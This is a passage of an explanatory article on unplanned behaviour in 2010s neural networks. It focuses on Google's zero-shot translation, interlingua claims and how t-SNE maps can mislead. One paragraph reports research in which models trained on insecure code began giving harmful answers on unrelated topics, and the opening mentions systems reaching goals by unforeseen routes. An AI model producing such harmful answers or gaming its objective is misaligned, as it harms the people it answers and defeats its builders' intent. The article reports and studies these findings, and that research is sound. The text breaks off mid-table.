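# Behaviour that designers did not predict in machine learning systems of the 2010s

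## What does it mean to say that designers did not predict a system's behaviour?

In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Artificial neural networks have been the field's leading method since the early 2010s, and researchers who trained them during that decade kept finding abilities and internal structures that nobody had specified. The best-known case is Google's translation system of 2016, which could translate between two languages even when its training data contained no sentence pairs for those languages. Other networks developed internal units that responded to recognisable things, and some systems reached their goals in ways their builders had not imagined.

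Accounts of these findings tend to use "not programmed", "unexpected" and "emergent" interchangeably, though the terms mean different things. "Not programmed" is true of almost everything a neural network does because of how people build one.

### What builders write and what training sets

A neural network is a long calculation that passes numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, through layers of simple units to produce an answer. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a large language model, a network that predicts text, has billions of them.

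The designers choose the data, the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect) and the training objective, or loss, which is the quantity that training should reduce. They do not write the parameters, which start at random values. A procedure called gradient descent then sets them. It computes the loss on some examples, works out for each parameter how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly, and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each parameter w becomes w − η × (∂L/∂w), where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a small number. If the slope ∂L/∂w is 0.8 and η is 0.1, w drops by 0.08. The procedure repeats these steps, often many thousands of times.

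An invented example makes this concrete. Take a row of ten lamps and a network that should answer whether at least six of them are lit. The input is ten numbers, 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for a dark one. Three units form a middle layer, and each computes

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b)

where the x's are the lamps, the w's are the unit's weights and b is its constant. An output unit combines the three activations into a number between 0 ("no") and 1 ("yes"). That makes 37 parameters: eleven for each middle unit and four for the output. The loss is the average squared gap between the network's output and the right answer. Ten lamps allow 1,024 patterns. The builders train on 700 and hold back the other 324.

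The middle layer produces three activations for each pattern of lamps, such as (0, 4.1, 0.7). An ordered list of numbers like this is called a vector, and the activations that encode an input are the network's representation of that input. Two inputs with nearly the same vector get nearly the same answer, because the output unit receives only the vector.

If the network is also correct on the 324 patterns left out of training, it generalises to new inputs. How well it generalises depends on the training data. If the builders had left lamp ten dark throughout training, its input would always have been 0, so the slope of the loss with respect to its weights would also have been 0, and plain gradient descent would have left those weights at their random starting values. The first time lamp ten lit up, it would add an arbitrary number to each unit's total.

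Suppose training goes well on the full range of patterns, and someone who looks inside the network finds a middle unit whose activation rises with the number of lit lamps. The network seems to count, though nobody wrote code for counting. The same thing happens in larger networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in an image network, early layers might come to detect edges and deeper layers faces, and that the features at every layer come from training, not hand-coding.

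### Four questions to ask of a case

Developers describe their own products in these terms. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company designs the rules of training, not the specific behaviours that result. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) concedes that the developers do not understand how their models do most of what they do. This is true, but it is a weak claim about any particular behaviour, because it applies equally to behaviour the designers wanted. Nobody programmed the lamp network's correct answers any more than its counting, and a spam filter that catches spam as intended does so with weights that nobody chose. The claim does establish that builders cannot work out a network's behaviour from the code they wrote, so they have to test for it.

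More informative questions are whether a behaviour was specified, whether anyone sought it, whether it was unexpected, and whether it survived controls.

A behaviour is unspecified if the builders did not write it into the objective, the labels (the right answers that come with the training examples) or the architecture. In the lamp network, the builders specified the yes-or-no answer but not the count. If they had forced the ten weights within each unit to be equal, every activation would have depended only on the number of lit lamps. The architecture would then have specified the count, even though no label included it.

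Designers may try to get a behaviour that they did not specify. For example, they might hope that a network will develop a counting unit, keep its middle layer small to encourage one, and look for it afterwards. Finding the unit would then be a success, and it would be misleading to report it as an accident.

Whether the count was unexpected depends on what people believed beforehand. The count should surprise few people, because the right answer depends only on how many lamps are lit. A unit that tracked whether the lit lamps were next to each other would be much more surprising.

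The finding also needs controls. If the builders had drawn the starting weights at random between 0 and 1 and set the constants to 0, the activation of an untrained middle unit would already correlate with the number of lit lamps at about 0.87, because every weight is positive and each extra lamp raises the total. An observer who checked only the trained network would wrongly attribute this correlation to training. A causal intervention is a stricter test. With three lamps lit, the observer replaces the unit's activation with the value it takes for eight and checks whether the answer changes to "yes". If it doesn't, the network may contain a count without using it.

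OpenAI ran tests of this kind on small language models in which it had forced most weights to zero. One model had to close quoted text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers isolated a handful of connections that seemed to perform this task. Those connections still performed it after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted those connections. This is about as strong as such evidence gets, though the behaviour is very simple and the models are far smaller than commercial ones.

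### Three senses of "emergent"

The word "emergent" came to machine learning with a long history in physics and philosophy, and it can mean at least three things.

In one sense, a property is emergent if the whole has it and the parts lack it. The classic statement is *More Is Different* (1972), by the physicist Philip Anderson. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. An ammonia molecule turns itself inside out some 30 billion times a second, as quantum mechanics allows. Heavier molecules of the same shape do so more slowly or not measurably, and for a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms the idea no longer makes sense. The sugar molecule lacks a symmetry that the laws have. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, after they had every fundamental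 law they needed.

Emergence in this sense is a relation between parts and wholes, and doesn't depend on what anyone expected. It is also an easy standard to meet. The lamp network meets it because no single weight can distinguish a majority from a minority. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) therefore also require a new and shorter description that predicts the system without tracking its parts, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without following each molecule. They note that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because someone designed or trained them to produce the large-scale behaviour. They argue that most of what writers call emergence in language models is better described as learning, inference or compression.

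In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) proposed a different criterion. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules that govern the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier. A live cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One five-cell starting pattern, the R pentomino, spreads in all directions, and it is not apparent from the rule whether it will grow for ever. Simulation shows that after 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits a region of 51 by 109 cells.

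Bedau insists that this has nothing to do with human ignorance, because even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. The R pentomino is not an ideal example, since he says only that no shortcut is known. His general argument is stronger. People can build a universal computer out of Life patterns, so no algorithm can decide for every pattern whether it will ever stabilise. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds the condition that the large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a full listing captures them.

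Training a network looks much like this. The data, the starting values and the update rule (with any random choices made along the way) fix the final parameters, and for most networks nobody knows a faster way to find them than to run the updates. An exception is a single linear unit with a squared-error loss, where a formula gives the best weights directly. Bedau says that weakly emergent properties are still predictable in principle, because one can run the simulation and observe them. He adds that anyone who runs many random Life patterns can measure how often a glider, a small travelling shape, appears, and can then give a reliable probability for the next pattern without deriving the result. A forecaster of trained networks might hope for similar regularities.

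The remaining sense is surprise. In the late 1990s, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère turned it into an explicit test in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*. A designer describes a system in terms of local interactions, and an observer who knows the design describes the running system in other, larger-scale terms. The behaviour counts as emergent if the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to that observer. A robot's wall-following failed the test, although its designer had called it emergent, because anyone who knew that the robot both sought walls and avoided obstacles could work out the result. On this test, a behaviour can also stop being emergent without any change in the system. Simulated birds that flock under three steering rules passed when they first appeared in 1987, but arguably no longer did by the time of the test, because computer graphics had made the technique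 familiar.

Machine learning papers mix these senses of "emergence" and add their own. Krakauer and colleagues found the word used for sudden jumps in performance as models grow, which is close to an influential definition from 2022, and for any ability that a model was not explicitly trained to have. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* lists translation between language pairs missing from the training data as a common example of emergence. A reader cannot tell from the label alone whether anyone was surprised.

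### Why surprise is hard to document

To show that a result was unexpected, we need to know what people believed before they saw it, and they seldom write that down. In *Predict science to improve science*, the economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) observe that scientists often judge a new result by how surprising it is, yet have no systematic procedure for recording opinion before a study. People make that judgement afterwards, and the same economists warn that by then hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew the answer all along, has come into play (quoted in Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*). The evidence for this bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication and two failed ones for a founding experiment from 1975.

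Published papers can understate or overstate how much a result surprised the researchers. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) gives the example of Ann, a researcher who has a hunch that one technique will beat its rivals. A different one wins, but she publishes the result in vague terms as confirmation of what she had supposed from the start, so the literature does not record her surprise. This is called HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) hypothesises that fierce competition in the field may encourage HARKing, but does not measure how often it happens. Researchers may also exaggerate their surprise. Ronald and colleagues complained that the label "emergence" had become a way to grab attention, and suggested that researchers document their expectations before applying it.

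A group that included the researcher Owain Evans found that further training on insecure computer code made language models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the group ran a small survey in 2025 asking people to predict the result before hearing it, and that they did not expect it. Even recorded surprise does not settle what a result means. Eva Vivalt, writing in The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*, notes that a result that surprises experts may point to a flaw in the study. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with other training data and raised the rate of harmful answers in small models from 6 to 40 per cent. A reader replied beneath their post that the new data resembled the test questions more closely, and that the original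 effect had nearly vanished on questions fixed in advance. The researchers answered that the dispute depended on what counts as "broad".

Most systems of the 2010s came with no survey of what people expected, so the evidence about expectations is usually indirect. A team that designed an experiment to look for a behaviour had evidently thought of it, even if its paper calls the result surprising. An earlier publication arguing that a method could not work is good evidence of what at least part of the field believed. Statements of surprise made to a journalist or in a press release after the result are much weaker evidence.

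## How did Google's system translate between languages it had never seen paired?

In 2016 Google Translate supported 103 languages. Using a separate network for each direction of translation would have required more than 10,000 networks, or over 200 just to translate into and out of English. Google's researchers wanted one network that could handle many language pairs. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) built one by making a small change to the training data. They then tested it on language pairs that were missing from the data, a task they called zero-shot translation.

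### The network for one language pair

They started with a network that translated in one direction, such as English to French. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) had described this network two months earlier. The network consists of an encoder, an attention mechanism and a decoder, all trained together.

Before a sentence enters the network, a program splits it into word pieces. It keeps common words whole and breaks up rare ones, so that "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud" in an example from Wu and colleagues. A vocabulary of at most 32,000 pieces can then cover an almost unlimited number of words. Each piece has its own vector, which is also set during training.

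The encoder turns this list of pieces into a list of new vectors, one for each piece. It has eight layers, and the bottom one processes the sentence in both directions, so the vector for a piece can depend on the pieces before and after it.

The decoder produces the translation one piece at a time. For each output piece, some parts of the source sentence matter more than others, and the attention mechanism calculates how much. It computes a score s for every source piece, based on the encoder's vector for that piece and the current state of the decoder. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

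pₜ = exp(sₜ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_M))

Here M is the number of source pieces and pₜ is the weight of piece t. The context vector for that step is the sum of the encoder's vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If a three-piece sentence gets the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the context vector consists mostly of the vector for the middle piece. The decoder combines the context vector with a vector that reflects the output so far, and computes a probability for every piece in the vocabulary. The process repeats until the system outputs a symbol that marks the end of the sentence. In practice the system builds several candidate translations at once and picks the one with the best overall score.

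The network trains on pairs of sentences that are translations of each other. For each piece of the correct translation, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that piece, given the source sentence and the correct pieces before it. Raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the loss for that piece from 1.61 to 0.51. The encoder's vectors only have to help the decoder predict the next piece, because the objective contains no term for meaning and places no direct requirement on the vectors.

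### One extra token

Johnson and colleagues did not change this architecture. They added an artificial token to the start of each source sentence to specify the target language, and trained a single network on a mixture of sentence pairs from several language pairs. All the languages shared one vocabulary, usually of 32,000 pieces. The token has a vector and passes through the encoder like any other piece. Another group had already used a token in the source sentence to control how polite a translation was.

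No token indicates the source language, so the network has to infer it from the words. This makes a word ambiguous if it has the same spelling but different meanings in two of the languages. Johnson and colleagues found that the rest of the sentence almost always resolved the ambiguity.

Suppose a network trains only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, so that Portuguese to Spanish is untrained. One training example might be the Portuguese sentence "O gato dorme", with the token for English in front of it, and the translation "The cat sleeps". The encoder produces its vectors, the attention mechanism weights them, and the decoder gives some probability to "The" as the first piece. Gradient descent then changes the parameters to raise that probability, and does the same for the pieces that follow. Another example might be an English sentence with the token for Spanish and a Spanish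 translation. It changes the same parameters, because the network has only one encoder, one attention mechanism and one decoder.

Suppose that, after training, someone puts the token for Spanish in front of the Portuguese sentence "O gato dorme". Training included Portuguese input and Spanish output, but never together. The system runs its usual calculation and outputs "El gato duerme" if the encoder's vectors for the Portuguese sentence are similar enough to those for "The cat sleeps" for the decoder to use them, and if the token still pushes the output towards Spanish.

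Neither of these follows from the training objective. In this example, every Portuguese sentence came with the token for English and every English sentence with the token for Spanish. The network could have reached the same loss by ignoring the token and inferring the output language from the source language. It would then have translated the Portuguese sentence into English even when given the token for Spanish. The method can only work if the source language appeared as a source in training and the target language appeared as a target.

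### Pivot translation and BLEU

Translation software could already handle missing language pairs through pivot translation, or bridging. To translate Portuguese into Spanish, one system translates the sentence into English, and a second translates the English into Spanish. English is the usual pivot because so much text exists in both English and another language. Pivot translation takes twice as long as direct translation, and any mistakes in the first step carry over into the second. It can also lose information that English does not express. For example, Portuguese and Spanish have different words for "you" when addressing one person and when addressing several, but English uses the same word for both.

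To compare the methods, Johnson and colleagues used BLEU, a measure that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, had introduced. It scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its word sequences match a human reference translation. In the notation of *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013), the formula is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where p₁ is the share of single words in the translation that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. A word that occurs twice in the reference can count at most twice. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of translations that are shorter than the reference.

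Suppose the reference is "the old cat is asleep on the red mat" and the system produces "the old cat sleeps on the red mat". Seven of its eight words match the reference, as do five of its seven two-word sequences, three of its six three-word sequences and one of its five four-word sequences. Multiplying these four fractions gives 0.0625, and the fourth root of that is 0.5. The translation is one word shorter than the reference, so this is multiplied by a brevity penalty of about 0.88. The resulting BLEU score is 0.44, or 44 on the usual scale, for a translation that most readers would call perfect. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where such chance differences in wording partly average out.

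BLEU is most useful for comparing systems on the same test sentences. Scores for different languages or test sets are hard to compare, and a higher score does not always mean better translations. Wu and colleagues, for example, trained a version of their network directly on a score similar to BLEU. Its BLEU scores rose, but human raters did not prefer its translations. Johnson and colleagues reported only BLEU scores for their zero-shot translations, with no human ratings.

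### How well zero-shot translation worked

The main test was Portuguese to Spanish. Johnson and colleagues trained one network on two directions, Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, and another on four, translating both languages to and from English. The two networks had the same number of parameters.

| System for Portuguese to Spanish | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system, pivot through English | 28.99 |
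| Neural networks, pivot through English | 30.91 |
| Neural network trained directly on Portuguese–Spanish pairs | 31.50 |
| Zero-shot, two training directions | 21.62 |
| Zero-shot, four training directions | 24.75 |
| The four-direction network after a little training on Portuguese–Spanish pairs | 31.77 |

Zero-shot translation worked, but it scored lowest of the methods compared. Even the better network scored six points below neural pivoting, which translates through a third language. It also scored below pivoting with the phrase-based technology that Google was replacing. Its practical advantage was that it took half as long as pivoting.

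Portuguese and Spanish are also a favourable pair because they share many words. Even a Portuguese sentence left untranslated would score some points against a Spanish reference. Johnson and colleagues do not report a score for untranslated Portuguese, so it is hard to tell how much of the 21.62 or 24.75 reflects translation. Spanish to Japanese is a better test because the languages have little in common. A larger network trained on twelve directions, all to or from English, scored 9.14 on this pair when translating directly and 18.00 when translating through English. The ability therefore extended to unrelated languages, though direct translation scored only about half as high as translation through English.

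The advantage of four training directions over two is harder to explain. The extra data had Spanish as a source and Portuguese as a target, the reverse of what Portuguese to Spanish translation needs. Johnson and colleagues describe the gain as unexpected and attribute it to an interlingua, a representation of meaning common to all the languages, for which they also offer visual evidence. The token may be a simpler explanation. With two directions, the network could infer the output language from the source language. With four, English sentences had translations in both Portuguese and Spanish, so the network had to use the token to tell which was wanted. It may therefore have followed the token more reliably when translating Portuguese into Spanish. The BLEU scores are consistent with both explanations, and both could be partly right.

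The last row of the table is not zero-shot, because Johnson and colleagues trained the four-direction network further on real Portuguese–Spanish pairs. It scored slightly higher than the directly trained network with about a tenth as many of these pairs, which suggests that it had already learned most of what the task required before the extra training.

Google's researchers studied the effect of direct data more closely with Russian, Belarusian and Ukrainian. They trained one network only on pairs with English. They trained another from the start on those pairs and on direct pairs between Russian and the other two languages. They made a third version by training the first network further on a small part of the second one's data, for 3 per cent of the original training time.

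| Direction | Zero-shot | Direct pairs from the start | Brief further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian to Russian | 56.53 | 82.50 | 78.63 |
| Russian to Belarusian | 58.75 | 72.06 | 70.01 |
| Russian to Ukrainian | 21.92 | 25.75 | 25.34 |
| Ukrainian to Russian | 16.73 | 30.53 | 29.92 |

The brief further training closed between 85 and 96 per cent of the gap in each direction, with almost no effect on translation to and from English. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the zero-shot scores were high because the languages are related. Relatedness alone cannot explain the Belarusian scores, because Ukrainian is also closely related to Russian and scored far lower. Scores above 80 are extraordinary for machine translation, and the Belarusian test set may have contained sentences that were nearly identical to their Russian versions. The table also lacks pivot scores, so it shows how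 much direct data helped but not whether zero-shot translation was a good choice when no direct data was available.

### Sentences and tokens that mixed languages

Johnson and colleagues also gave their networks kinds of input that were absent from training. One network had learned to translate Japanese and Korean into English. They gave it a sentence that started in Japanese and ended in Korean, and it produced "I am a student of Tokyo University." Its translations of the all-Japanese and all-Korean versions had used "at Tokyo University". It translated other mixed sentences badly, and sometimes copied part of the source instead of translating it.

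They could mix the target languages too, because the token is only a vector. In place of the token for Japanese or Korean, they fed the network a blend of the two:

(1 − w) × Japanese token + w × Korean token

With w at 0 the output should be Japanese, and with w at 1 it should be Korean. The output usually switched from one language to the other when w was around 0.5, rather than becoming a hybrid language in between, as one might expect. For the English sentence "I must be getting somewhere near the centre of the earth", the output was still Japanese at 0.56, a mixture at 0.58, Korean with an unnatural word order at 0.60, and more natural Korean at 0.70.

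As the share of Belarusian rose in a blend of the Russian and Belarusian tokens, the translation of "I wonder what they'll do next!" changed from Russian to Ukrainian and then to Belarusian, even though neither token stood for Ukrainian. This may be because training had placed the vector for Ukrainian between the other two, but the researchers did not check this. They present these cases as selected examples and do not count how often each outcome occurred.

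According to the researchers, the switches are abrupt because the decoder also learns which words tend to follow one another. Once a translation has begun in Korean, the Korean already in the output makes more Korean likely, and the token matters less as the sentence goes on. The same mechanism could cause errors in zero-shot translation, because if the first word comes out in the wrong language, the rest of the sentence is likely to be in that language too.

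### What the builders expected

Johnson and colleagues contrast the Portuguese to Spanish scores with "the initial expectation that this would not work at all". The same words appear in the peer-reviewed version, published in October 2017. They wrote the sentence after they had the result, and they do not say who held this expectation or when. Still, earlier work by another group makes the expectation believable.

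In June 2016, Firat, Sankaran and colleagues had tried to translate between unpaired languages with a different design, described in *Zero-Resource Translation with Multi-Lingual Neural Machine Translation*. Their network had a separate encoder and decoder for each language, and the languages shared only the attention mechanism. They trained it on English paired with Spanish and English paired with French, then connected the Spanish encoder to the French decoder. The output scored less than 1 BLEU, against 20.4 for translating from Spanish into English and then into French. They wrote that this naive approach "does not work at all", and suspected that the French decoder could not use vectors from an encoder it had never been trained with.

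Firat and colleagues got around the problem by making artificial training data. They took English–French sentence pairs, had the network translate the English halves into Spanish, and used the resulting Spanish–French pairs to train a copy of the attention mechanism. After 1,000 such pairs, direct translation scored only 0.47. After a million it scored 17.61, or 21.46 if the network also received an English translation of the Spanish sentence. Johnson and colleagues cite this work and say it aimed directly at zero-shot translation, which it did not achieve without the extra training. The low expectation at Google may well have come from this work.

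However, the same experiments gave some reason for hope. Firat and colleagues gave their network a sentence in Spanish and French at once and averaged the two context vectors at each step. Its English translation then scored 31.35, compared with about 28 from either language alone, although training had never included double inputs. The gain itself proves little, because averaging the output probabilities of two separate networks helped just as much. But averaging the vectors would probably have produced nonsense if they had been incompatible. Firat and colleagues took this as a sign that the languages had come to share a space, and predicted "large progress in near future" on translation without direct data.

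In the same week of November 2016 that Google's paper came out, Ha, Niehues and Waibel posted a very similar method in *Toward Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with Universal Encoder and Decoder*. They also used one encoder and one decoder for all languages, and they put a symbol for the target language at both the beginning and the end of the source sentence. They labelled every word with its own language as well. When they tested German to French without training on any German–French pairs, their two versions scored 9.70 and 10.77. Translating through English scored 13.41, and training directly on German–French pairs scored 16.65.

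Ha and colleagues wrote that they did not expect such a primitive method to work well, and that they were not surprised that translating through an intermediate language worked better. In the weaker version of their system, 21 per cent of the words and nearly 10 per cent of the sentences came out in the wrong language. They attributed this partly to the symbol marking the target language, which was too weak to keep the output in French.

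Google's team discovered zero-shot translation by deliberately testing for it. In the company's announcement, *Zero-Shot Translation with Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Schuster, Johnson and Thorat (2016) recall that sharing parameters between language pairs inspired them to ask whether the system could translate a pair it had not been trained on.

"Unpredicted" is therefore a poor description of the main result. Neither the training objective nor the data included the zero-shot direction, but at least three groups tried to achieve such translation in a single year. People seem to have doubted whether it would work without any extra training, and "unexpected" is fair for that narrower claim. Nobody appears to have recorded a numerical forecast, so there is no way to tell whether 24.75 was far from what an informed colleague would have guessed. "Unexpected" better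 describes the gain from the extra training directions, because the researchers explain what they would have expected and why the opposite happened.

### What Google put into production

Google had already begun to move its translation service to neural networks. Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (2016) announced the single-pair system in September, which made 55 to 85 per cent fewer errors than the phrase-based system on several major language pairs. On 15 November the company extended neural translation to eight languages. According to Android Authority's *Google Translate rolls out better text translations in eight languages* (2016), the update covered translation to and from English, and the eight languages made up over 35 per cent of queries.

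A week later, Schuster and colleagues wrote that the multilingual system was "running in production today for all Google Translate users", and that multilingual networks served 10 of the 16 recently launched language pairs. Those 16 pairs were eight languages translated to and from English, for which Google had plenty of direct training data. Nothing in the announcement indicates that users were getting zero-shot translations, and given the scores above, Google would have had little reason to offer them instead of pivoting through English.

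The multilingual networks gave Google a simpler and cheaper service. In its largest experiment, one network with 255 million parameters replaced twelve that had 3 billion in total, and took roughly a twelfth of the computing time to train. BLEU scores fell by 5.6 per cent on average, or by 2.5 per cent with a larger network of 650 million parameters. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) described a single network trained on 103 languages, with more than 25 billion examples.

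## Did Google's system represent meaning independently of language?

Johnson and colleagues attributed part of their network's success to an interlingua, an idea much older than neural networks. In classical interlingual translation, one program analyses a sentence and writes its meaning in an abstract code that belongs to no language, and another generates a sentence in the target language from that code. This saves work because each language needs only one analyser and one generator. Groups in Cambridge, Leningrad and Milan worked on the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and a project in Utrecht in the 1980s used a modified form of Esperanto as its code.

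Designing the code was the hard part, because it had to express every distinction that any of the languages makes. This is difficult even for a narrow subject and may be impossible for language in general. Google's researchers did not design such a code. If their network had formed one anyway, training would have produced something that people had struggled for decades to write by hand. The researchers did look for one, though, so it would count as unspecified but sought.

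### A strong claim and a weak one

The word "interlingua" can refer to two different claims about a network. The strong claim is that the network has a single code for meaning, so that "The cat sleeps" and its Portuguese translation produce nearly the same vectors. The weak claim is that translations of a sentence produce vectors that are more similar to each other than to those of unrelated sentences, but still differ by language.

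If the strong claim were true, nobody could work out the source language from the vectors. An English sentence would have the same encoding whether the target was French or Japanese, apart from some record of the target-language token. Zero-shot translation would be about as good as translation through English, because the decoder would receive the same vectors for a Portuguese sentence as for its English equivalent, and it has learned to turn those into Spanish. Under the weak claim, related languages would overlap more than unrelated ones, and zero-shot translation would work for some pairs and fail for others.

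On this reading, the Portuguese to Spanish scores were already evidence against the strong claim in 2016, since zero-shot translation scored six points lower than pivoting. But the researchers also examined the vectors.

### A map of 9,978 vectors

The researchers used a network that had learned to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. They collected 74 triples, each consisting of an English sentence and its Japanese and Korean equivalents, and had the network translate every sentence into the other two languages. This gave six translations per triple, or 444 in total, including zero-shot translations between Japanese and Korean. The network computes one context vector (the weighted sum of the encoder's vectors) for each piece of output, so the 444 translations produced 9,978 of them.

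People can't visualise hundreds of dimensions, so the researchers used an algorithm called t-SNE to map the vectors into three. They gave all the points from each triple the same random colour. The map showed clusters, each of a single colour. One cluster held the translations of a sentence about the altitude of the stratosphere, and when the researchers recoloured it by source language, all three languages appeared in it.

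The paper's descriptions of this result vary in strength. The abstract says the analysis "hints at a universal interlingua representation", while the conclusion says the models "learn a form of interlingua representation". How well the map supports either statement depends on how t-SNE works.

### What t-SNE can show

The algorithm tries to keep neighbours together. For each point i, it converts the distances to all other points into probabilities:

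p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j in the original space, and the sum runs over every point k other than i. The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The algorithm sets it so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a number called the perplexity, which the user chooses. For each pair, t-SNE then combines p(j|i) and p(i|j) into one value, pᵢⱼ. It computes a similar value qᵢⱼ from the distances on the map, using 1/(1 + distance²) in place of the exponential, and moves the points around by gradient descent to reduce

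Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This total is high when close neighbours in the original space end up far apart on the map. Other features of the data can get lost. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) showed with simple examples that cluster sizes on a t-SNE map mean nothing and that the distances between clusters may mean nothing either. At a perplexity of 2, even 500 random points seemed to form dramatic clusters. Wattenberg and Viégas also worked on the Google translation paper, so the team knew about these problems.

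*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) bears directly on the two claims. It uses the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. Suppose that in one network the squared distance is 1 between a sentence and its translation and 9 between unrelated sentences, while in a second network these distances are 101 and 109. The extra 100 multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by the same factor, which cancels out, so t-SNE can draw exactly the same map for both networks. Yet unrelated sentences are three times as far apart as translations in the first network and only 4 per cent further apart in the second (10.44 against 10.05).

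Bergam and colleagues proved that any neatly clustered t-SNE map could come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They also built an "impostor" version of a real data set on 2,638 cells, which had much weaker clusters but produced a map nearly indistinguishable from the original's. Earlier researchers had proved that sufficiently well-separated clusters do show up as clusters in the map. A network with a true interlingua would therefore produce a map like Google's, but so could a network in which translations were only slightly closer together than unrelated sentences.

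The map still shows that the vectors' nearest neighbours tended to come from the same triple. The algorithm had no information about which sentences were translations of each other, so chance clumps would not have matched the colours. However, 74 triples is not a demanding test, and part of the match is trivial, because the English sentence in each triple was the source for two of the six translations, and those two inputs differed only in the token. Numbers such as "10km" can also look the same in all three languages. The more informative finding is that Japanese, Korean and English sources shared a cluster, which supports the weak claim.

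### The separate cluster

Johnson and colleagues reported that not all their networks produced such clean maps. They plotted 459 translations from 153 triples for the network trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. A large region of this map consisted mainly of zero-shot translations from Portuguese to Spanish. Other zero-shot translations were close to those from the trained directions, but the network evidently processed many sentences differently when it translated from Portuguese to Spanish.

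The researchers then checked whether this was related to translation quality, using the original 1,024-number vectors rather than the map. They measured the distance between each zero-shot translation and the same translation from a trained language pair. To do this, they treated each translation's context vectors as points along a curve, stretched the curves to a common length, and averaged the distance between corresponding points. The correlation between this distance and the BLEU score was −0.42, so translations further from the trained ones tended to be worse.

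This is arguably better evidence than the map of clusters, because it connects the representation to how well the network translates. The evidence is still modest, since a correlation of −0.42 means that distance accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in BLEU, although BLEU is so noisy for single sentences that the true relationship may be stronger. If the strong claim were true of this network, there would also have been no separate region to investigate.

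### Translations in the wrong language

In 2019 another team at Google, which included Melvin Johnson, examined the failures more closely in *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues). They trained a single network to translate between English and German and between English and French, using the Transformer, a newer architecture built around attention. German to French scored 17.00 when translated directly and 26.25 when translated through English. French to German scored 11.84 directly and 20.18 through English.

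Much of the output was in the wrong language. When the network was supposed to translate German into French, only 60 per cent of the sentences came out in French. 14 per cent were in English and 25 per cent were in German, usually because the network had copied the source. When it was supposed to translate French into German, only 54 per cent came out in German.

The researchers then compared the two methods only on sentences where the direct translation was in the right language. Pivoting's lead fell from more than eight points in both directions to 0.5 in one and 2.7 in the other. Easier sentences cannot explain the narrower gap, because both methods translated the same ones. For more than half of the sentences, the decoder could therefore use encodings from a language it had never been trained to translate into that target. The larger problem was that it often produced the wrong language.

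### Why a network may ignore the token

In *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations* (2019), Gu, Wang and colleagues found an explanation in the training data. They trained several Transformers on the same European Parliament texts, always with English as either the source or the target, and varied details such as the starting weights and the number of examples per training step. Nearly all the models did equally well on the translation directions they were trained on, but their results differed widely on the untrained directions, where one model failed completely.

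The explanation relies on mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty is the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the p's are the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A choice between two equally likely languages has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between source language and output language is

I = H(output) − H(output, given the source)

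Take a network for English, Spanish and French, and suppose that each direction in the training data is equally common.

| Direction | English-centred data | All six directions |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| English to French | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Spanish to English | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| French to English | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Spanish to French | none | 1/6 |
| French to Spanish | none | 1/6 |

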